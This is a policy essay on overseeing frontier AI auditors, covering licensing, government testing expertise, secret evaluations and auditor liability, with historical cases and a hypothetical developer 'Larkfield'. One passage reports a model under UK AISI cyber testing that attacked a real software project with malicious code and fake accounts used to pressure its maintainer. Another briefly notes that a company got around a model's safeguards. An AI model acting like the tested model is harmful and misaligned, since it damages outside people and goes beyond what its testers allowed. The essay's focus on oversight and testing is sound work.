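An audit, like a benchmark, misses the same problems each time it is repeated. Raji and colleagues cite NIST's regular tests of facial recognition software. For years NIST didn't measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups, so it missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The problem came to light after outside researchers examined those differences. An AI supervisor should therefore reserve some of its budget for tests that the auditor didn't run.

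The best argument for repeating one whole audit instead is that the agency would have to gain access to only one company's systems and learn how they work, while partial re-checks would require this at all six. The table counts only the re-checked parts and not this preparation, so it understates the work of checking everyone. With a very small staff, an agency might reasonably repeat the decisive parts of every audit and examine one developer more thoroughly each year. But it shouldn't leave any audit unchecked, because a single wrong audit could allow a catastrophe.

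### What a licence must contain

Finding a bad audit achieves little if the agency can't act on it. Under a bare register, which California considered in AB 1405, an agency can do little more than remove the auditor's name from a list. Until 2010, even CMS had limited control over the Joint Commission's hospital programme, because the programme got its status from a statute rather than from CMS's approval.

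A licence for frontier AI auditors should include at least the following conditions, several of which CMS already uses for accreditors:

- *A defined scope.* The licence should specify which kinds of risk and which oversight functions the auditor may cover. CMS approves each type of programme separately, so an accreditor can lose its hospital approval and keep the one for hospices. An IVO could similarly lose its authority over biological testing alone.
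- *An expiry date.* If the licence lapses after, say, three years, the auditor has to show that it deserves a new one. Without an expiry date, the agency has to build a case for taking the licence away.
- *A standard of accuracy.* For example, the agency might open a review if more than 5% of re-checked results fell outside an agreed margin of error. An auditor can dispute a vague finding of "poor quality" in court for much longer than a breach of a stated limit.
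- *Access to evidence.* The auditor must keep its test logs, notes and correspondence with the developer, and hand them over on request. Refusal should be a ground for withdrawal in itself, since an agency can't re-check work that it can't see.
- *Rules on conflicts of interest.* These should ban consulting for developers that the auditor examines, and require it to report changes in ownership or funding.
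- *Prior approval of new methods.* CMS reviews changes to an accreditor's standards and inspection process before they take effect. Because AI tests go out of date quickly, the agency would need to decide within weeks and allow urgent changes immediately.
- *Penalties short of withdrawal.* The agency should be able to publish its criticisms, require a correction plan, put the auditor on probation or stop it from taking new clients.
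- *A handover plan.* If the auditor loses its licence, it must pass its records to a successor, and the law should specify how long its existing reports remain valid.

The PCAOB shows how a milder penalty can work. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential for 12 months, which gives the firm a chance to improve in private, and then publishes any that the firm hasn't dealt with. In September 2026, it released further parts of two reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026).

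### Withdrawing a licence when there are few auditors

An auditor that covers most of a market has little cause to fear losing its licence, because its clients would be hard to reassign. In 2021 the Joint Commission covered nearly 3,000 hospitals, 83% of all accredited hospitals, while the three other hospital accreditors together covered 587. If CMS, the US Medicare agency, had withdrawn the Joint Commission's approval, those nearly 3,000 hospitals would have needed a new inspector, and state agencies already gave first inspections low priority where a private accreditor could do them. CMS never said it renewed the approval to avoid this, and it renewed small accreditors too, so the Joint Commission's size may not have been the reason.

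Frontier AI could easily reach the same position. Suppose there are three licensed IVOs, one of which audits Larkfield and two other large developers. The agency finds that this IVO invented some of its test results. If the agency withdraws the licence at once, the IVO's three clients will be breaking a law that requires them to have an IVO, although they may have done nothing wrong. The other two IVOs might take months to hire enough staff and learn the developers' systems. The agency could suspend the requirement in the meantime, but three of the most capable models would then go without an independent check.

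The agency could limit the damage by withdrawing the licence in stages. It could first stop the IVO from taking new clients, then move its most dangerous work to another auditor, and finally remove the licence. This may be too lenient if the IVO invented results, since developers and the public would have to rely on a dishonest auditor in the meantime. In that case, the agency could require the IVO's staff to finish urgent work under an outside manager chosen by the agency.

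Preventing the dependence would be better. A law could bar any IVO from auditing more than a third of the largest developers, although this limit might be impossible to meet if only two or three IVOs are qualified. The law could also fund a reserve auditor that does some work every year and can expand quickly.

Hospitals have a more reliable alternative, because a state agency can take over inspections when CMS removes a hospital's deemed status. The equivalent for AI would be a public body that could itself audit a developer for several months. CAISI has a small budget and a shrinking staff, and could hardly do that for three developers at once.

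## Keeping enough expertise in government

A public body can take over from a failed auditor only if it still employs people who can do the auditor's work. In aviation and shipping, American agencies let private organisations do most of the inspecting, and found out after fatal accidents how little their own staff understood.

### How capacity disappears

Capacity loss tends to follow a sequence in which each step looks reasonable at the time:

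1. *The work moves out.* An agency hires a laboratory to run its biological tests, because the laboratory is faster and has better equipment.
2. *Skilled staff follow.* The agency's biologists now read reports instead of running tests. The best ones leave for the laboratory, and the agency doesn't replace them because it has little for them to do.
3. *Officials stop being able to question results.* The remaining staff can check that a report is complete. They can't tell whether the testers gave up too early on a difficult attack.
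4. *Approval becomes a formality.* Officials accept every report because they have no basis for rejecting one, and their signature is now the "rubber stamp" that federal contracting guidance warns about. The laboratory may even draft the next contract, since nobody at the agency knows what to ask for.

The agency saves money at the first step, but the damage may appear only years later, under a different minister. Even if the agency cancels the contract in a day, it may need years to rebuild its team.

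An agency can also reach the third step without losing any staff, if the technology changes faster than they can learn. This may be the more common route with frontier AI.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of their own certification. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, Boeing employs and pays the people who make certification findings on the FAA's behalf. An outside auditor would be more independent, so the 737 MAX case is better evidence of what regulators can fail to understand than of how an IVO would behave.

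The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it force the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. By 10 March 2019, two had crashed after MCAS activated wrongly, killing 346 people.

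FAA officials approved the 737 Max's MCAS software without fully understanding it. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* says that Boeing's technical description of MCAS left out details of when it activated and how far it could push the nose down. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

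People who were supposed to be representing the FAA had some of the missing information. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, with a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the test.

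The official inquiries emphasised different causes. An international panel of aviation experts found that the FAA had lacked the resources and expertise to vet the design changes fully, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who held FAA authority, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing* (2019). In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture for what they called "grossly insufficient oversight". The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House staff did not accept this as a defence, because they thought a process that could still end in two such crashes was defective.

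The FAA lacked both information and expertise, and these problems need different remedies. Hiring more engineers would not have helped the FAA assess a simulator result that Boeing never sent, so the agency needed a right to the information. But an engineer who knew MCAS well might have asked how long pilots took to react. Similarly, officials who have tested other AI models will have a better idea of which records to demand from Larkfield, the invented developer, when it plans to release L4.

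### What changed, and what the FAA has handed back

The House investigation led to the bipartisan Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021). The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say over who may serve in a company's ODA unit, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. It also stops the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress therefore kept delegation but took back some of the judgements that had gone wrong. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one on how to certify new technology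 in an existing aircraft model.

The FAA has since returned one task to Boeing in stages. In 2019 it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates for both again, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA staff issuing them in the other weeks. According to FAA (2025), this would free FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. After Boeing's and the FAA's inspections produced comparable findings for eight months, the agency let Boeing issue all of these certificates from 20 July 2026, according to FAA (2026).

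Alternating weeks is a good way to test whether a private inspector can be trusted, but the FAA could do this only because it still had inspectors capable of the work. The announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's staff presumably knew that the FAA was comparing their weeks with its own. More importantly, this kind of certificate is the last step in production and concerns an individual aircraft. The fault in MCAS lay in the design, so even a perfectly built MAX had it. The results support delegating compliance checks, but they don't show that a private body can safely judge whether a new design is adequate.

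An AI agency could use the same method for benchmarks. Its own staff and a private auditor would take turns testing successive versions of L4, and the agency would compare how many problems each found. With only a few versions a year, a meaningful comparison would take much longer than eight months.

### The sinking of El Faro

The sinking of the cargo ship El Faro is a clearer example of inspectors losing their skills. The 40-year-old American ship went down near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, and all 33 people aboard died. The Coast Guard was responsible for its safety inspections, but the ship was enrolled in the Alternate Compliance Program, under which a classification society does most of them. Classification societies are private organisations that write technical standards for ships and charge shipowners for surveys. El Faro's was the American Bureau of Shipping.

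The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, mainly blamed the captain for the sinking because he did too little to avoid the storm and relied on outdated weather information. Delegation was not the main cause, but investigators also looked at how well the programme worked for other ships. When Coast Guard specialists examined El Faro's sister ship, El Yunque, they found serious corrosion that was probably years old. The safety board concluded that the programme was not effective in making ships meet the required standards, and that many other ships in it were probably in poor condition.

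The Coast Guard's own investigators found that the service had lost some of the expertise it needed to supervise the societies. Its inspectors had fewer chances to learn on large American cargo ships once the societies were doing most of the inspection work, and many lacked the training and experience to challenge surveyors who did it every day. The Coast Guard still had the legal authority to board a ship, reject a survey and keep the ship in port, but its inspectors had no reason to use that authority if they didn't recognise a problem such as a corroded ventilation duct.

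Congress responded in 2018 with a law that requires the Coast Guard to have an office for supervising these societies. The office must have inspectors, investigators and auditors who can examine every aspect of the societies' work.

### How many people AI oversight needs

Stein and colleagues, who wanted public bodies to carry out the most safety-critical AI tests, estimated how many staff this would require. In other American industries, they found about 1,800 public auditing staff in aviation, 1,200 in medical devices and 40 in nuclear plant cybersecurity. Public bodies that mostly supervise private auditors, as in accounting, had fewer than 30. Stein and colleagues concluded that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of people for AI.

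This is a rough estimate, as they acknowledge. They adjusted each figure to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion, and got estimates ranging from 100–200 people on the medical-device model to 1,250–2,000 on the nuclear one. The industry has grown enormously since, so the same calculation would produce much larger numbers today, although there are still only a few frontier developers to examine.

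It is more useful to estimate staffing from the work required. Stein and colleagues assume that investigating a single threat from one model could take up to a dozen auditors. An agency that tested L4 for four threats (biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) would need up to 48. If three developers released models in the same month, it would need up to 144, plus staff to license auditors and investigate incidents. So "hundreds" is plausible if the government tests every model itself, but a few dozen people could do a worthwhile share.

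Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body can employ more generalists if it only supervises private auditors. But Coast Guard inspectors struggled to supervise technical work that they rarely did themselves, which is a reason for caution.

### What public bodies have now

DSIT, the British government's technology department, reports that UK AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the AI Act, not on testing frontier models.

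CAISI's budget is usually given as $10 million, which is its annual appropriation from Congress. IFP, a think tank, puts the total for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP assumes that a specialist earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and costs about $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 specialists and leave nothing for computing power.

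Several proposals would give CAISI more:

| Proposal | Annual cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | Basic tests of new models for the most serious risks |
| The President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | Rapid testing of frontier models, and evaluations of Chinese ones |
| IFP's full version | $84 million | Everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI |
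| FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | An expanded centre with its own high-security computers |

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to provide the money later.

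A larger budget would not solve the problem of pay, because federal salaries are capped and AI companies can offer an experienced researcher several times the maximum, often with shares. IFP points out that NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has special authority to pay some senior scientists more than the usual cap, and that CAISI could borrow people from universities and other agencies. Government can also offer influence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job advertisement, promises "direct lines" to the Prime Minister's office. That will attract some people who could earn more elsewhere, but few agencies can make the same offer.

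A test's budget also affects what it can find. UK AISI has warned that cheap evaluations may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency with little computing power could repeat an auditor's test of L4, get the same reassuring result, and still be wrong about what a well-funded attacker could do.

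Some of CAISI's test design is already moving to the private sector. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry and the first to come out of its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This may well be a good arrangement, since Scale can probably hire chemists more easily than CAISI can. But CAISI still needs its own chemists to judge whether the questions are hard enough. It also needs them to notice if the questions happen to suit one company's models, because Meta agreed last year to buy almost half of Scale.

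### An office created in a definition

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work of supervising IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Critics object that the bill barely creates this office. The post appears in one line of the definitions, which lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it without Senate confirmation. The bill has no section to set up the office, authorises no money for it, gives it no special power to hire experts and allows it to charge only limited fees.

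The earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The new bill drops both provisions.

The Under Secretary would still have a lot to do. A new office would have only 180 days to write the rules for IVOs and safety frameworks. It would then have to judge licence applications and review incident reports. If five companies fell into the top tier, it would also receive at least ten IVO reports a year on those companies' internal systems and have to decide whether to believe them.

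The sponsors could fairly reply that Congress normally provides money through separate spending bills, and that a committee can add staff and hiring powers before a vote. But the duties would become law on enactment whether or not Congress funded them, and an office without experts would start at the third step of the sequence. The 2018 shipping law is a simple model because Congress wrote both the office and the expertise of its staff into the statute.

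### Should the government run the tests itself?

If supervising private auditors requires so much expertise, the government could instead use that expertise to do the testing itself. Public testers would keep their skills through practice, and they would not depend on Larkfield for their next contract. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026) adds that a government body could use classified information more easily and would fit into familiar lines of authority.

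Sexton also warns that agencies can take years over decisions that AI companies need within months, and that a White House that controlled the testers could misuse them. In June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Sexton, the directive did not follow from any systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The episode shows why a testing body needs some independence from the people who issue the orders, though supporters of public testing could fairly answer that it also shows what happens when a government lacks a capable testing body.

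CAISI's independence is in doubt. Reuters reported, citing The Information, that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others hope that closer ties will bring more money.

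Companies can also influence tests that the government runs. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests. At the time, the FAA was under intense public scrutiny for having trusted Boeing too much.

Skilled public testers make serious mistakes too. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the cyber abilities of an Anthropic model with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. UK AISI is probably the strongest public testing body in the world, so a government can't assume that moving tests in-house will make them safe.

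A private laboratory with the same settings could have had the same accident, so the incident is not a good argument for private testing. The institute's response is some evidence for keeping experts in government. Its staff replayed the scenario under different conditions to find out why the model had behaved as it did, and published the results in October. An agency that had only commissioned the test would have had to ask the contractor to investigate its own mistake.

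### The minimum that each side accepts

Leicht, a policy writer, makes one of the strongest cases for relying on private evaluators. Leicht argues that they already have the talent and know how AI companies work. They would also remain useful whichever department won the political fight to control AI, whereas expertise built in one department could end up in the wrong place if another won. Leicht concedes that evaluators may become too friendly with the companies that host them, so the government will need "some executive capacity after all" to oversee them.

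The main proposals leave the government with different amounts of work:

| Position | What the government does itself | What private evaluators may do |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht | Supervises evaluators and acts on their findings, with no stated minimum of testing | Monitor developers from inside and investigate incidents |
| Sexton | Funds CAISI with at least $100 million a year, whichever system Congress chooses | Vet models before release, if Congress chooses IVOs |
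| IFP | Runs core tests of new models for weapons, cyber and similar risks, even in the limited version | Most tests of general ability |
| Stein and colleagues | Takes a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internals | Governance audits, security audits and simpler tests, under public supervision |

Everyone cited here would keep some experts in government, but they disagree over whether officials must run tests themselves or only need to be able to judge tests run by others. Leicht argues that overseeing evaluators is a bit easier than overseeing the training of frontier models, which is probably true. But the Coast Guard's experience suggests that officials who stop doing the work gradually lose the ability to judge it.

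A reasonable minimum would therefore be for government staff to repeat the decisive parts of private audits and also run one full test a year in each area of catastrophic risk, on a model they choose. With a dozen people for each of four risks, this would take 48 specialists and cost about $17 million a year at IFP's rates, excluding computing power. That is more than CAISI's current budget but well below the $27 million the President has requested.

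If Congress provided less funding, the agency would do better to keep full teams for two or three of the four risks than to spread a few generalists across all of them. It should then tell ministers which private reports its staff can no longer judge, so that nobody mistakes the agency's signature on those reports for an independent review.

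## Handling secret and dangerous tests

Officials who repeat part of a private audit need to see the questions and answers the auditor used. The law may forbid private auditors from seeing the questions and answers for some tests of Larkfield's L4 model.

### Why some tests are hard to outsource

An examiner can't mark L4's answers about nuclear weapons without knowing the right answers, many of which are state secrets. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out without inside knowledge. An evaluator without a security clearance who got a correct design from L4 could therefore be holding classified information without knowing it.

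Test results can be as sensitive as the questions. If a laboratory published L4's biology scores question by question, an attacker would learn which parts of the model's advice to trust. A record of a successful attack on L4's safeguards would also show others how to repeat it.

The model itself can be a hazard during testing. Developers frequently give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A private laboratory that tested L4 this way would hold a more dangerous version than any customer can buy, and the laboratory might be easier to steal from than Larkfield.

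The need for secrecy depends on the type of risk. The knowledge needed for nuclear tests is classified. Much of the relevant biology is in published journals, so biologists without clearances can design and run many of the tests, provided they restrict the detailed results. The results of a cyber test are most dangerous before someone fixes the software flaw they expose, but the test itself can also do harm if the model reaches real computers.

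Stein and colleagues favor giving critical tests to public bodies partly because the tests involve sensitive information. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because qualified researchers without a clearance can't challenge a classified benchmark as they could a published one. A government that outsources secret tests therefore has to do more of the checking itself.

### The company that vetted people for security clearances

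US Investigations Services (USIS), a private company, checked the backgrounds of people who needed federal security clearances. It is a closer precedent for secret AI tests than the contractors who worked as armed guards and interrogators, although they did more violent harm. USIS began in 1996, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, privatized its investigations office, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014). By 2014 contractors were doing 70% of these investigations, and USIS did almost half of the contractors' share.

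For each case, USIS investigators interviewed people, checked records and wrote reports. A reviewer at the company had to check every report before USIS sent the case to OPM. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleges that USIS skipped this review for one or more reports in at least 665,000 cases between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40% of its total. Staff allegedly used a program that marked reports as reviewed in bulk, and one wrote of having "Flushed everything like a dead goldfish". Many of the underlying investigations may still have been sound, since the skipped step was the review.

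The payment terms encouraged USIS to skip reviews. OPM paid 90% of the price when USIS declared the review complete and submitted the case, and the rest when the case closed. USIS received nothing for a case while it waited for a reviewer. According to the complaint, managers calculated how many cases they had to release to meet revenue targets, and skipped reviews rose at the end of each month, quarter and year. OPM also paid USIS $11.7 million in bonuses for 2008 to 2010, partly for timely work.

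The contract already required a review of every report, so better drafting wouldn't have solved the problem. OPM needed to know whether the reviews had happened, and it had given USIS a role in checking. Under a second contract, USIS did the final review of many cases on OPM's behalf, including cases its own investigators had worked on. Federal staff reviewed the rest. The Justice Department alleges that USIS used what it learned from the second contract to predict which cases federal staff would examine, and made sure to review those. It also allegedly stopped skipping reviews while OPM's auditors were on site.

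OPM had some warning. An earlier audit by OPM's inspector general found that the support contractor was closing deficient cases, and that OPM's own random reviews had lapsed for the second half of fiscal year 2009. In April 2011 OPM told USIS that four of its employees had released 13,113 reports in one week. To review them all in a 40-hour week, each employee would have had to finish one every 44 seconds. USIS blamed technical problems. Later that year OPM awarded it two new five-year contracts, one worth $2.46 billion and the other up to $288 million. The lawsuit came from Blake Percival, a senior manager who said USIS had fired him for refusing to release unreviewed cases.

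How much harm the skipped reviews did is unclear. OPM re-examined a sample of 1,100 cases from the 103,369 larger investigations that had allegedly missed the first review and that USIS had also closed. It found that 90.7% were complete or properly explained, 6.1% were incomplete but, in OPM's view, usable, and 3.2% lacked required checks or left issues unresolved. Across all 103,369 investigations, 3.2% would be about 3,300 cases. McFarland (2015), OPM's inspector general, reread 120 of the sampled cases for *Results of the OIG's Special Review of OPM's Quality Assessment* and rejected 21 that OPM had accepted. OPM had already called 13 of those incomplete, and the disagreement was only about whether they were still usable. Most of the investigations therefore seem to have been adequate, but a single bad clearance can do great damage. USIS had vetted Edward Snowden and Aaron Alexis, who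 killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, although the complaint doesn't mention either man.

The allegations never reached a trial. OPM let the contracts end in September 2014, and USIS and its parent company filed for bankruptcy the following February. The government had sought more than $1 billion, but the companies settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. The Justice Department noted that there had been no determination of liability. Other agencies had to deal with the doubtful files. TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the tax service, was still examining them in its *Review of Questionable Background Investigations* (2018), four years after the contracts ended.

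The government took back only part of the work. From 24 February 2014, only federal employees could do the final quality review (Government Executive, 2014). The Defense Department later took over the investigations from OPM, but the companies Peraton and CACI have fieldwork contracts until December 2027, each worth up to $2.25 billion (Defense Daily). Keeping contractors for the fieldwork is defensible, since government-run vetting had its own failures. When congressional auditors examined 530 of the Defense Department's investigations in 1999, the vast majority fell short of federal standards, and half took 204 days or more.

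The same division would suit secret tests of L4. A contractor could run them, but it shouldn't do the final review of its own work or learn in advance which tests officials will repeat. The agency should also hold back a large part of the fee until its own staff have checked a sample.

### Research centres that work for the government

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) gives governments an intermediate option between ordinary contractors and their own employees. It is a privately run organisation, often part of a university or non-profit, that meets a long-term research need for a government sponsor. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has run one, Lincoln Laboratory, since 1951.

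Long-standing procurement rules give these centres more access than ordinary contractors, including to other companies' confidential data. In return, a centre must be free of organisational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and before renewing it the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre. The rewrite of the procurement rules may change these terms. Larkfield could show such a centre the inner workings of L4 with less fear that the centre would use them to win business.

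Similarly, the Energy Department owns its national laboratories, and private contractors run nearly all of them. These laboratories already employ people who know how nuclear weapons work, so they can mark L4's answers without the government sharing its secrets with anyone new.

A centre like this may become as hard to replace as USIS was. After ten years of testing, it might hold the only full record of how successive models performed, and its sponsor might have nobody left who could do the work. Public ownership reduces this danger. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, on its own until 2006. After a series of management and security failures, the Energy Department put the contract out to competition and a consortium took over. Another consortium replaced it in 2018. The site and most of its staff stayed in place both times, but the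 university also stayed on as a member of both winning consortia.

An agency that sponsored an AI centre should therefore own the test questions, the results and the computers. It would also need enough expert staff to keep control of the centre's work, as the Office of Federal Procurement Policy requires for critical functions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of this kind for the Commerce Department. It argues that the centre could recruit from the same pools as industry and still be independent of commercial interests. The claim about recruitment is plausible, because a centre's staff aren't on the federal pay scale. Independence would need some protection, since research laboratories are customers of AI companies. Los Alamos, for example, has used OpenAI's models in its research, and a laboratory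 that relies on a developer's model may hesitate to report that the model is dangerous.

### How governments run these tests now

Officials have found a way to help an AI developer address nuclear risks without giving away many secrets. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. Officials tested Anthropic's models for these risks and then gave the company a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as questions about power stations. But the developer can guard only against what the list describes, and outsiders can't judge whether the list is good enough.

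In May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

A second American system deals with cyberattacks. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed in June, agencies measure models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. According to IAPS, a think tank, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The administration finalised the tests in August, but an official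 did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a published hacking test would soon end up in models' training data and could help attackers. But the government could publish the procedure without the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its errors. It proposes that existing federally funded research and development centres, including Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while federal agencies keep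 the final decision. This would take longer and cost more, but the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

That would make the assessors independent of developers, but less independent of the government. The centres it names already work for the agencies that run the benchmark, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A centre that depends on defence contracts might be reluctant to report that the NSA had classified L4 wrongly. The assessors would be more credible if they also sent their reports to a congressional committee with the right clearances.

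The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after the attack on a real software project in July. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how the institute designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped with the work. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing.

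Secure facilities are of little use if developers won't submit their models for testing. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) describes September reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Public testers therefore need the same legal right of access as private auditors.

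### Choosing who runs the secret tests

Public staff are the safest choice where the government can hire enough of them. They can see classified material, they have no other clients, and officials can direct them without renegotiating a contract. Their main drawbacks are low pay and small numbers. A dedicated research centre can offer better pay and keep a specialist team together for decades, but it takes time to set up and could become too important to close.

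Private teams could start sooner if their members already hold clearances. Outsiders can't easily tell how many evaluators could do this, because federal rules forbid companies to advertise their clearances. Generally, only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many AI researchers. Private evaluators would also have to let officials vet anything they published, which would limit their freedom to warn the public.

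Letting these teams take secrets back to their own offices would add another risk. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that the Defense Department's security agency recorded 815 violations by cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. Nearly three in five were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. The agency also found more than 1,000 open weaknesses at contractors' sites. These figures don't show that contractors are more careless than officials, and a violation doesn't always mean a secret has leaked. But the agency already supervises thousands of sites, and GAO found gaps in how it assesses the risks.

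Private teams should therefore work inside government facilities, on government computers, and leave their notes behind. A team testing L4 could bring its own methods, but the agency would hold the model and the results. Federal employees would decide which parts to repeat and do the final review. The team should also be barred from working for Larkfield during this work and for some time afterwards.

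Who should run the tests depends on the risk. Tests for nuclear risks belong in the national laboratories, which already have the knowledge, with federal staff reviewing the results. For cyberattacks, public staff should choose the targets and control the network, but private specialists could do much of the attacking inside a sealed system. Private teams can do the most in biology, since many of the best experts work outside government and much of the science is public. An agency with little money could start with biology, hiring a private team with security clearances to work in a government building and having two or three of its own biologists check the work.

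## Deciding who answers for a wrong audit

Even if federal staff review every secret test, some dangerous models will pass. If Larkfield's L4 contributed to a disaster after a clean audit, the people it harmed could sue Larkfield, but a large enough disaster might bankrupt the company. The victims would then want to know whether the auditor owed them anything. European courts have spent more than a decade considering that question in a case about breast implants.

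### What TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million faulty breast implants between 2001 and 2010. To save money, it had filled them with a home-made gel instead of the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, was the notified body that had to approve PIP's quality controls. It inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud after an inspection in March 2010.

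TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and reviewed the implants' design documents. It never tested an implant, and the law did not require it to, as the company points out in *PIP breast implants* (2023). It also announced each visit in advance. PIP used the warning to switch production to the approved gel and hide every trace of the unapproved gel, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court.

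About 400,000 women were affected, most of them in Latin America. PIP went bankrupt, and its founder received a four-year prison sentence. PIP's insurance policy covered only harm that occurred in France, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) held that the EU's ban on nationality discrimination didn't apply to such clauses. For many of the women, TÜV was the only solvent company left to sue.

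### One set of audits, two outcomes

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the law required of a notified body. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. It also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim compensation from them.

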